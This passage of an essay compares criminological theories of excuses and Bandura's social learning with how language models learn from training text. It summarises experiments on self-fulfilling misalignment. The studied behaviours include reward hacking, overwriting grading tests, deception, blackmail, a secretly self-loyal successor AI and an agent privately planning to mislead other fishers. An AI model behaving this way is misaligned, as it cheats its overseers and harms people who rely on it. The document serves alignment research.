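| Diffusion of responsibility | "Everyone on this shift does it." | Denial of responsibility |
| Distortion of consequences | "The company will never miss it." | Denial of injury |
| Dehumanization | "The owners are leeches." | Denial of the victim |
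| Attribution of blame | "They didn't pay my overtime, so they asked for it." | Denial of the victim |

The two lists overlap heavily, although sociologists wrote one to explain juvenile delinquency and a psychologist wrote the other with atrocities in mind. None of the cashier's excuses contains information about how to open a till or hide the loss. Some may be true, since the owners may really have withheld the overtime, and an excuse can work just as well when it is true.

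### Whether the excuse comes first

People who make such excuses tend to be more aggressive. A 2014 meta-analysis by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel combined 27 samples of children and adolescents and found an average correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. That is about 8% of the variation in aggression, far more than the surveys found for violent games. But the correlation was larger in studies that got both measures from the same source. Children who fight are also likely to agree with some of the statements in moral disengagement questionnaires, such as that it is all right to fight to protect a friend.

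A more basic difficulty is that an excuse can follow the act. Sykes and Matza accepted the common view that offenders rationalize afterwards to feel better, but argued that excuses also come first and make the act possible. They had little evidence about the order, and described the research of the time as "scattered and fragmentary". They cited Donald Cressey's study of embezzlers, many of whom recalled thinking of the money as a loan. But Cressey interviewed them in prison, where they had good reason to remember it that way.

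Excuses are also very common. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* quotes a description of them as "universally condemned while being universally used". If nearly everyone makes excuses, having one can't distinguish offenders from other people, though many offences might still require one.

In experiments, researchers can make sure the excuse comes before the aggression by supplying it themselves. In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson let students overhear a remark about people they were about to give electric shocks. Students who heard the people described as little better than animals chose stronger shocks than those who heard a neutral description. Experiments with justified violence on television also present the excuse first, although Lachlan's results suggest that a likeable hero may explain much of their effect. So an excuse provided in advance can increase mild aggression in a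 laboratory. Researchers have not established whether thieves and violent offenders usually have their excuses ready before a first offence.

Whether excuses come before or after the offence may matter less for people who offend repeatedly. A cashier who steals on impulse and only later decides that the employer won't miss the money already has that excuse before the next theft. Excuses could then explain why people keep offending even if they don't explain why people start. This would also fit the Florida results, in which the company youths kept affected those who had already committed a given crime but had little effect on the rest.

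### Excuses in entertainment

Sykes and Matza noticed that popular stories supply the same excuses. Robin Hood robs people who deserve it, and the tough detective breaks the law because the law is failing. Sykes and Matza thought a delinquent might see himself in a similar role. Later researchers have looked for Bandura's mechanisms in violent films and video games, including in a 2014 content analysis of games. A typical action film might use several at once. The villains have kidnapped a child, they wear masks, the hero has orders to stop them, and the audience never meets their families.

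*Does Elevation Reduce Viewers' Enjoyment of Media Violence?* assumes that such cues let viewers enjoy violence that would trouble them in real life. The researchers tested whether stirring people's moral feelings beforehand would interfere with this. Participants who felt moved by inspiring material enjoyed a violent programme less afterwards and had more helpful attitudes. There was also some evidence of the opposite effect, through mixed feelings and absorption in the story.

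This evidence is about enjoyment and attitudes. People can enjoy watching Robin Hood every week without stealing anything themselves, and an excuse that makes a fictional killing fun to watch may not help anyone excuse a real one. Enjoyment could still matter indirectly, because the cues keep people watching and make the hero likeable.

### What this predicts for training text

The human evidence suggests that text that offers excuses may affect how a language model is inclined to act more than text that teaches techniques. For example, two stories might each involve an AI agent that moves its employer's money into an account it controls. The first describes every transfer in detail and treats the agent as a thief. The second mentions the transfers in one sentence, but the agent first reasons that the company would only waste the money, that no one will be hurt, and that its operators broke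 their promises to it. A filter for dangerous details would remove the first story and keep the second, which is the one more likely to change what the model does if Sykes and Matza are right about people and models resemble people in this respect.

Removing descriptions of criminal techniques from the training data would still be worthwhile in some cases, because it makes a model less useful to criminals. A user who wants to steal already has a motive and needs instructions, which the model can give only if it has learned them. Deleting or rebutting excuses for crime might instead make the model less likely to act badly when nobody asks it to.

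Excuses matter to people because people have moral standards that would otherwise hold them back. A model early in pretraining has no such standards, which is a serious reason to doubt the analogy. It may simply learn that text about theft is likely to follow a certain kind of reasoning. Excuses might have more effect, or a different one, on a model that developers have already trained to behave well, because that training gives the excuses something to get around.

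Developers could test the prediction by training otherwise identical models on four versions of the same stories, containing the technique, the excuse, both or neither, then measuring what each model knows and its misalignment rate. They could also put the excuse before the act in some stories and after it in others, an order that criminologists have had to reconstruct from offenders' memories. The prediction would fail if detailed but disapproving accounts of theft raised the misalignment rate as much as vague accounts that excused the theft.

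## How next-token training differs from watching

Criminologists have to ask whether an offender's excuse came before the offence. Order also matters in training text, because a language model predicts each part of a story from the parts before it. Divide a short story into a situation s, an act a and a consequence c, in that order. Given the situation, the probability of the rest of the story is

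p(a, c | s) = p(a | s) × p(c | a, s)

The first factor is the probability of the act in that situation. The second is the probability of the consequence once the act has happened. The training loss uses negative logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

−log p(a, c | s) = −log p(a | s) − log p(c | a, s)

The consequence of an act appears only in the last term of the training loss, so an ending can't change the score on the act before it. If a boy in a story hits his brother and their father punishes him, the model learns from the punishment how fathers respond to fighting.

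### A worked example

Suppose a model is trained on many stories in which someone provokes a character. The character hits back in 70% of the stories, and is punished in 80% of those cases. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will make the character hit back 70% of the time when it continues a new story of this kind. It would do the same if every character who hit back in the training stories were punished, or if none were. In Bandura's 1965 experiment, by contrast, seeing the adult punished made children imitate less.

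The punishments start to matter when a prompt specifies the outcome. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a provoked character escapes punishment. Of every 1,000 stories in the collection, 700 contain a blow, and 140 of these go unpunished. Another 285 stories have neither a blow nor a punishment. The probability of a blow is then

p(hit | unpunished) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.285) ≈ 33%

If nobody in the collection had punished hitters, it would be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.285), or about 71%. A user who asks for a story that ends in punishment will get one that includes a blow 97% of the time.

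Later training can have the same effect as the prompt. A developer could have the model write 1,000 stories, discard those that end in punishment and train it on the rest. Without any special request, the model would then write a story in which a character hits someone 33% of the time, and a second round would reduce this to about 9%. If nobody in the original text punished hitters, the same procedure would leave the figure slightly above 70%. The model learns about punishment from the original text, but this knowledge affects which act it writes only when something, such as the prompt or later training, favors some outcomes over others.

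The procedure works because the model writes the endings itself. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that a model in reinforcement learning likewise trains on the rewards its own actions obtain. If those rewards come from a real task, they depend on what actually happens, so stories about punishment would matter only if the model considered likely consequences before acting.

Two things complicate this picture. First, in longer texts, a punishment can become part of the next situation. A character whom the headmaster punishes in chapter two may walk away from a fight in chapter three, and a model trained on many such books will learn that punished characters tend to stop. Second, the model will also learn from any story that mentions a strict headmaster before the fight begins. In both cases, the model learns about deterrence from how the characters behave.

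The same weights also compute both factors. When a model learns that blows lead to punishment, the probability it gives a blow may therefore change too, and the formula doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. The model might associate hitting with disgraced characters, and so write less of it for respectable ones, or it might associate provocation more closely with fights. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five language models that training links concepts whether or not one causes the other. They argue that this explains both why models draw correct conclusions from new facts and why they invent false ones. Any deterrent effect that depends on such links is therefore hard to predict without an experiment.

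Some researchers already select training text by what the characters do, regardless of the author's comments. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes instructions for a filter that rejects a synthetic document if it reports that an AI assistant broke its rules, even if the writer calls this a failure. The filter still allows documents that describe a hypothetical violation or list things the assistant should avoid. This approach fits the formula, but the filter's existence is not evidence that it works better than one that accepts misconduct the writer condemns.

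### Attention, memory and reproduction

Of the four processes in Bandura's theory, attention has the weakest counterpart in pretraining. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that children choose what to attend to and when to act or watch. A toddler with a new toy may try it out, copy a friend or ask for help. Models that learn by observation have no built-in way to decide which data would be useful, so engineers decide for them. A child can look away from a fight, but a model in pretraining has to predict every word of a written account of one, including the victim's cries, the policeman's questions and the narrator's opinion.

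Not every word has the same effect, though. If the model gave a token probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token that the model had considered 99% likely therefore gets about a hundredth of the push of one that it had considered 1% likely. This favours whatever is surprising, as human attention often does, but the model doesn't choose it. (Language models also have a component called "attention", which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. It is not a choice of what to learn from.)

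Language models are also trained on far more text than a person could read. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text are very roughly 4 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 50,000 years to read them. Bandura's children saw one adult with an unfamiliar toy, so that single example could make a large difference. One more quarrel will hardly change the predictions of a model already trained on a great many. For familiar situations, the share of stories in which people hit back probably matters more than any particular story.

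Retention has a counterpart, since training makes lasting changes to the weights. But a person can often remember a particular scene, while a model usually keeps only the combined effect of many texts, apart from passages it has memorised. Developers can add something closer to human memory. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) translates social learning theory into a store of past experiences and actions and a way to retrieve them. Such a store works while the model is in use and doesn't change the weights.

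What a model retains from training also stays fixed, unlike human memories. Dupoux and colleagues note that models learn essentially nothing after release. A child who tries out a punch, by contrast, sees what happens and may decide not to do it again. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, adds that people's attitudes keep changing with events, while a model's training text stops at a certain date.

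Reproducing a behaviour is easier for a model than for a child when the behaviour is writing. A model that can predict a threatening letter can write one. But a novel may say only that a character "broke into the bank's computers", and learning to write that sentence doesn't teach a model the commands. An AI agent with access to a computer would have to learn those from other texts or from practice. Bandura made a similar point about golfers, who can't see their own swings and have to correct them from feedback.

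### Motivation without fear

Bandura thought people can learn fear by watching others. In a 1962 experiment by Berger, which Bandura describes, observers heard a tone and then saw another person pretend to receive a painful shock. After several repetitions, the tone alone produced an emotional response in the observers, although nobody had hurt them. Bandura and Rosenthal later found that this learning was strongest in moderately aroused observers and weakest in those who were very calm or very upset.

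Next-token training has no step in which a character's suffering makes the model avoid what the character did. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a program that does learn this way, and their design shows how much they had to add. Their agent moved about a simulated sidewalk, where a run could end in the agent's "death" without any penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning gave it no reason to be careful. The researchers supplied a memory of 26 demonstrations that had ended badly. The same network encoded the demonstrator's behaviour and the agent's own, so that the program could compare the two. Whenever the agent's recent behaviour looked enough like a stored demonstration, it received a negative reward:

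total reward = reward from the environment + α × reward from resemblance

α sets the weight given to the resemblance. Agents trained this way survived longer. A language model may well represent a character's conduct and its own in similar ways, but pretraining includes nothing equivalent to the second term.

Language models may, however, have something like emotion. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports measurements of internal activity that researchers associate with frustration and desperation. In a base model, repeated rejection during a conversation raised these measurements by 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. Fine-tuned versions had lower readings on the same conversations and misbehaved less. Such states may therefore affect what a model does in use, but the experiment doesn't show that a frightening passage in the training text changes the weights more than a dull one.

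A finished assistant can also respond to consequences when it learns of them before acting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave models writing tasks such as essays, grant abstracts and translations, and told them in some prompts that the work would have harmful consequences. With outright refusals excluded, work done under those prompts won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for an ordinary competition (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 45.3%), compared with the 50% expected if the prompts made no difference. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this reluctance most likely came from post-training. In the terms used above, the consequence was part of the situation s, where it can affect the act.

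Motivation, the last of Bandura's processes, has no counterpart in pretraining. A partial substitute comes later, from reinforcement learning, the prompt, and the character that post-training teaches the model to play.

### Many characters and no single self

A child who watches an adult hit a doll can consider whether to do the same. A model in pretraining predicts what the person in the text will do, and the next text may be by or about someone completely different. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author, with no label showing which group that author belonged to.

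Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. The articles it wrote contradicted each other, as those in the encyclopedia did. But within each article, the model tended to keep to one author's beliefs, and Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote statements typical of that author 89% of the time. Andreas thinks it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, although it can imitate any of the authors.

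A story about a thug who hits people therefore mainly teaches the model what thugs do. In the formula, the character is part of the situation s, so the model learns separate probabilities of hitting for thugs and nurses. How far either probability carries over to an AI assistant depends on what kind of character the model treats the assistant as.

A model's concept of itself can be weak. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a model asked to write a diary entry as itself described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it described an AI's life in about half the cases. This is probably because people wrote nearly all the diaries in the training text, so the word "diary" influenced the output more than the word "yourself".

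The contrast with children is only partial. Bandura noted that observers usually combine elements from several demonstrators rather than copy one completely, which is one reason siblings develop different personalities. But a child who combines an aunt's jokes with a father's temper is still one person, who can later regret the temper.

Post-training gives a model something closer to a lasting identity. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why assistants sometimes write "our ancestors" when discussing human evolution. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4, when researchers wrote the start of its answer about a secret goal, completed the sentence with making paperclips, a standard example in writing about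 dangerous AI. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found related evidence in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where simple questions such as "How do you feel?" activated internal patterns that represent robots, or an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity.

It is uncertain how much of an assistant's behaviour this theory explains. In a summary of its *persona selection model*, Anthropic asks whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own, and whether longer post-training will make future models less like characters.

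### Which characters an assistant resembles

If the Assistant is one character among many, it might pick up habits from characters like it. People seem to do this too, since they are more influenced by demonstrators who are similar to them or have high status. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is the closest test of this in language models. Researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people, with no AI characters. In one set, half the stories featured helpful people and half featured dismissive ones. When someone said "don't do" something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

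In ordinary conversations afterwards, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. The gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20% when the rival character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. When the researchers instructed the same model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had therefore learned both habits, and the instruction determined which one appeared. This closely parallels the distinction between acquisition and performance, although it took a change of role to bring out the model's other habit, rather than the reward used with Bandura's children.

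Harmful habits also carried over. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories (1.7%) showed a helpful adviser who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. A polite character who turns nasty may therefore be a worse influence on an assistant than an obvious villain, much as Lachlan found that a likeable attacker encouraged hostile responses whatever the attacker's motive.

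The models could also infer a trait that the characters never stated. Some stories showed only through body language that a character enjoyed or disliked working on spreadsheets. The assistant later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after training on stories that showed enjoyment and 16% after stories that showed dislike, compared with 43% after neutral stories. Bandura reports that children similarly generalised beyond the words they had been given. After hearing an adult make up passive sentences, they formed passive sentences of their own from different nouns.

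The assistant adopted the habits of characters from universities such as Yale 49.6% of the time, and those of otherwise identical characters from less famous universities 21.7% of the time. This resembles the way pedestrians followed a man in executive clothing across the street. But the researchers think the model may represent the Assistant as the kind of person who went to Yale. They doubt that it was deferring to prestige, because earlier work had found that a source's credibility has little effect on what models come to believe.

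These results support the comparison with identification, but the stories were written for the experiments, and the models mostly learned to produce them as an assistant's reply. The effect also appeared in a base model trained on plain stories, though it was much weaker when the researchers mixed in text resembling ordinary pretraining data. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs influenced the assistant no more clearly than stories about people did. If further tests confirm this, removing only the stories about treacherous AIs will leave some of the influence in place.

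### Applying described facts to oneself

People can change their behaviour after being told what someone like them does, without seeing anyone do it. Language models can do something similar, called out-of-context reasoning, in which they use information from their training text that is absent from the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When asked to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Models can also make the reverse inference, from behaviour to description. Those trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices could later describe themselves as risky.

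Descriptions can also make later training more effective. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, with no sample conversations. When they then trained it step by step to behave like one of these chatbots, it showed more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour than a model that had not been trained on the description. A description might therefore make a behaviour easier to bring out later, even if it has little visible effect at first.

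What a model learns about itself in one role can also carry over to others, which counts against treating its characters as entirely separate. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers told models that they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor, and trained them on reactions that implied a belief such as being worthless. The beliefs persisted in every other setting tested. Models that believed they were worthless were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models with the opposite belief. They were no more willing to help with harmful requests, so not all of their behaviour changed.

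For a developer, the most important case is text that describes the assistant by name. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents saying that Claude tends to cheat to get high scores, without any examples of it doing so. In the largest model of one series, cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses. Documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. The researchers used a lot of text, at least 92 million tokens for each version. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects.

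A person who reads that people like them cheat may feel insulted and resolve to be honest. Nothing in next-token training produces that reaction, so an article that condemns Claude for cheating could still teach a model that Claude cheats.

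## Experiments that train models on depictions of AI conduct

If training Claude on documents about Claude can lead it to cheat, training on the web's many warnings about dangerous AI might help produce the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Three teams have tested it, and their results seem to conflict. Tice and colleagues found large effects in small models. Hu and colleagues found modest effects, which later training mostly removed. A team at OpenAI found little effect except on questions resembling the training documents.

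### Adding and deleting documents about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they deleted every document that a list of keywords flagged as discussing AI or portraying an intelligent machine badly. This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They trained further models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well or badly. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text and included research papers, news articles, lectures and plot summaries.

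In one of the test questions, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 such questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to test whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the misalignment rate on the questions with matching documents, with the rate on the textbook questions in brackets.

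| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% (40%) | 35% (29%) |
| Mostly deleted | 31% (22%) | 31% (25%) |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% (40%) | 27% (19%) |
| Bad AI added in the last 1% of training | 74% (68%) | 46% (39%) |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% (6%) | 13% (10%) |
| Good AI added in the last 1% of training | 1% (1%) | 15% (13%) |

Before post-training, the results mostly fit the hypothesis. Deleting text about AI lowered the misalignment rate, and adding documents about good AI lowered it much further, even on the textbook questions. Documents about bad AI had a weaker effect when spread throughout training, raising the rate by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. A model that guessed would choose the harmful option half the time, so the 51% could be close to guessing, but the 74% could not.

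After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout unexpectedly behaved better than the ordinary model, and even slightly better than the one with most AI text deleted. But adding documents about bad AI only near the end made the finished assistant behave worse than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues could not fully explain these results. They also noticed that the misalignment rate of the model trained on bad examples throughout had fallen early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples had not changed. There was only one training run for each kind of text, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

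The researchers also tested existing models of similar size. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, trained without the added documents, scored 15% on the matched questions, about the same as the models given good examples. Olmo 3 trained on roughly ten times as much text and had more extensive post-training. Adding good examples may therefore improve a small model's score on this test with less training, but developers can evidently get a similar score without them.

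### Good examples compared with deletion

Adding good examples worked far better here than deleting bad ones, which is the most useful comparison for a developer choosing what to do with harmful text. Doing both gave a rate of 4% before post-training and 16% after it, so deletion made little difference to the finished assistant once good examples had been added.

The documents about good AI often describe an AI that considers the harmful action, sees why it might be useful and decides against it. In this respect they resemble the newspaper articles about people who considered suicide and found another way to cope. Filtered training text contains few examples of an AI facing such a choice.

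Bandura's 1961 experiment had a similarly lopsided result. Watching the quiet adult changed girls' use of the mallet more than watching the aggressive adult did. The parallel is suggestive, but the groups of children were small and the result comes from a single measure of aggression.

The comparison also favoured the good examples because the researchers wrote them for the situations in the test, while the filter removed whatever mentioned AI. In one variant, Tice and colleagues tried good examples with no such connection to the test, adding 5,219 works of fiction that portrayed AI favourably, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories contained more tokens than the targeted documents used at the same stage, but lowered the misalignment rate much less. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may not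 be able to generalise from a loyal fictional companion to an AI that refuses to deceive its developers.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, mostly because of the fiction and role-play in the data.

A second experiment also suggests that adding good examples works better than removing text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant with clearly stated values reflects on what the document has said so far. Models trained on these comments from the beginning made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. A model trained with the harmful documents filtered out showed no such improvement. That filter removed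 harmful text in general, whereas Tice and colleagues tested removing text about AI.

### Documents that discuss cheating without showing it

Tice and colleagues wrote documents that describe an AI choosing an action, so a model could learn from them by imitation. Hu and colleagues removed that possibility by writing documents that said Claude engages in reward hacking but gave no examples of it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

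The researchers measured cheating with tasks that invite it, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. After training on documents about cheating, the largest model's rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, and that of a version of Claude Haiku rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents saying that Claude never cheats lowered Haiku's rate to 2.9%. However, the documents about cheating did not increase it in one of the other large models, and the researchers could not explain why. Some of the criteria for cheating were loose. In one task, a response could count as cheating if its language was pretentious.

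Tampering with a test is a clearer case, and it was much rarer. The researchers gave Haiku programming puzzles and the flawed code that would grade its answers. After training on the documents about cheating, Haiku tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on them.

Training the largest model on the documents that said Claude never cheats also made it reason more often about how to maximise reward. Such reasoning rose from 0.5% of responses to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after training on the documents about cheating. Some of the documents about an honest Claude argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward, so they recommended honesty while teaching the model to think about its score. Developers who write examples of good conduct therefore have to consider the motive they give the AI as well as its behaviour.

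Realistic post-training reduced test tampering to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in milder cheating remained, though some may be due to chance. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating in models that showed very little reward-seeking after fine-tuning. All of them began to cheat more, but those that had earlier trained on the documents about cheating sought reward substantially more than the others. Ordinary tests did not detect this influence of the documents, much as observing free play did not reveal what the children in Bandura's research had learned.

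### The same documents in a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried Tice and colleagues' documents on a much more capable model, similar in size to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Once the model had finished pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

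On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copy trained on good documents did best of the three and the copy trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and all three copies chose the harmless action more often than the small models had.

The order did not hold in conversations less like the documents. The tests covered deceiving users, blackmail and removing safety checks, among other things. The copies trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on all but two of them. The copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither.

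The three copies did not differ significantly on average in tests where they carried out tasks, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another.

OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct may help a model notice such misconduct, whichever choice the AI in them makes, and that reinforcement learning can then correct it more easily. This would explain why both sets of documents helped in conversation. OpenAI also suggests that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would improve their scores without changing how they behave elsewhere.

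### Why the results differ

The two studies of these documents found the same order when they used the same test. Their results differ mainly because OpenAI also ran tests less similar to the training documents, which Tice and colleagues' models were too small to attempt. OpenAI's results therefore don't refute Tice and colleagues' findings, though those findings don't show that good examples would improve an agent at work.

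The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues found large effects with about 500 million in their late-training experiments. Still, the same number of tokens might have less influence on a model that has already trained on much more text.

Model size has no simple effect in the newer experiments either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a specially marked setting, hoping that the models would confine bad behavior learned in later training to that setting. The method partly worked in a model with 120 billion weights, but did not work reliably in related models with 30 billion or 550 billion. They concluded that it is sensitive to the details of training.

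It matters when in training the documents appear, but the evidence on the best time conflicts. In Tice and colleagues' finished assistants, good examples in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as good examples throughout. Minder and colleagues found that their comments improved choices in moral dilemmas only if the comments appeared from the beginning. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. But comments added late still helped the model resist users who tried to trick it into harmful answers. The best time may therefore depend on which behaviour a developer wants to change.

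The training that follows the documents may matter most. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either motive. When fairness and cheapness later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing just 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one reduced this to 13%.

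In conversation, the altered model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. After reinforcement learning, a different model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when asked, but still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning. Training on documents can evidently change what a model says about its values without ensuring that it acts on them.

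Baines and colleagues also found that demonstrations of a rule worked better than general descriptions of it. The fine-tuning contained no examples for two of the charter's rules, so the model had to rely on the earlier documents. These documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but the gain shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of the two rules with general descriptions. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues, whose documents contained no demonstrations, found smaller effects than Tice and colleagues. Most of the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* come from single training runs in one simple invented setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

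These results partly support the sceptics. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that post-training will increasingly determine an AI's values, partly because developers are spending a growing share of their computing power on it. The argument depends on a stage's influence being roughly proportional to its computing power, which the project admits is only an intuition. The 164 examples, a tiny share of the training, suggest that influence need not be proportional to computing power. What post-training rewards also matters, since Hu and colleagues found that post-training could bring out a tendency the documents had instilled.

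### A shared lake

In *Social Priors* (late 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested Tice and colleagues' bad-AI documents on something closer to conduct. Five AI agents fished from a lake holding 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month, up to 100 tons, so the stock lasts indefinitely if each agent takes 10 tons a month. Five copies of the ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, sustained the stock for a full year in every run.

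When the researchers replaced one copy with a model trained on the documents about bad AI, only 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. When the replacement had instead trained on documents about people who use AI to help others, 14 of 15 groups lasted. Training on any large set of synthetic documents might make an agent clumsier, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

So documents about bad AI can affect what a model does in a situation unlike those they describe. One important difference from OpenAI's experiment is that, after training on the documents, the model had only 100 steps of practice at using tools instead of a full course of post-training. The agent also didn't behave much like a villain. It hardly ever planned to deceive the others, and it often described its catch as cooperative, so it may have misjudged what the group needed.

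The worst agents had trained on documents saying that most people who use AI chatbots want to exploit others. No group with such an agent lasted the year, and in every run the agent privately planned during its first month to mislead the others. The effect persisted when Kumar and colleagues rewrote the documents to leave out how the AI assistants behaved. Deleting every story about treacherous AI would therefore leave documents like these in the training data.

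### How bad text could make a model easier to correct

Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both connect their odd results to an experiment on offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. As expected, more 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove.

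Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in a space of internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For concept i, the researchers measure the worst overlap as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares a line with another. Three concepts spread evenly in two dimensions each have an overlap of 0.5. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't suppress it without disturbing unrelated concepts.

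Li and colleagues then compared a model trained only on clean text with one whose training text was 10% 4chan. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic responses. Steering means pushing the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses.

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
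|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |

The benefit depends heavily on the treatment, since the 4chan text barely improved the results of supervised fine-tuning. When the share of 4chan text went above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the model trained on clean text.

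Tice and colleagues' figures partly fit this account. On the matched questions, post-training lowered the misalignment rate by about 10 points in the ordinary model, and by more in both models trained on bad examples: 24 points when the examples appeared throughout training and 28 points when they came at the end. But the late examples had raised the rate so much that the model still had a higher rate than the ordinary model after post-training. A higher starting rate also leaves more room to fall, so these figures don't establish that the mechanism is the same. Rude language is easy to spot in almost any sentence, while disloyalty depends on what an AI's developers wanted, and a model may not represent it as a single direction.

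### Whether praise of good AI could backfire

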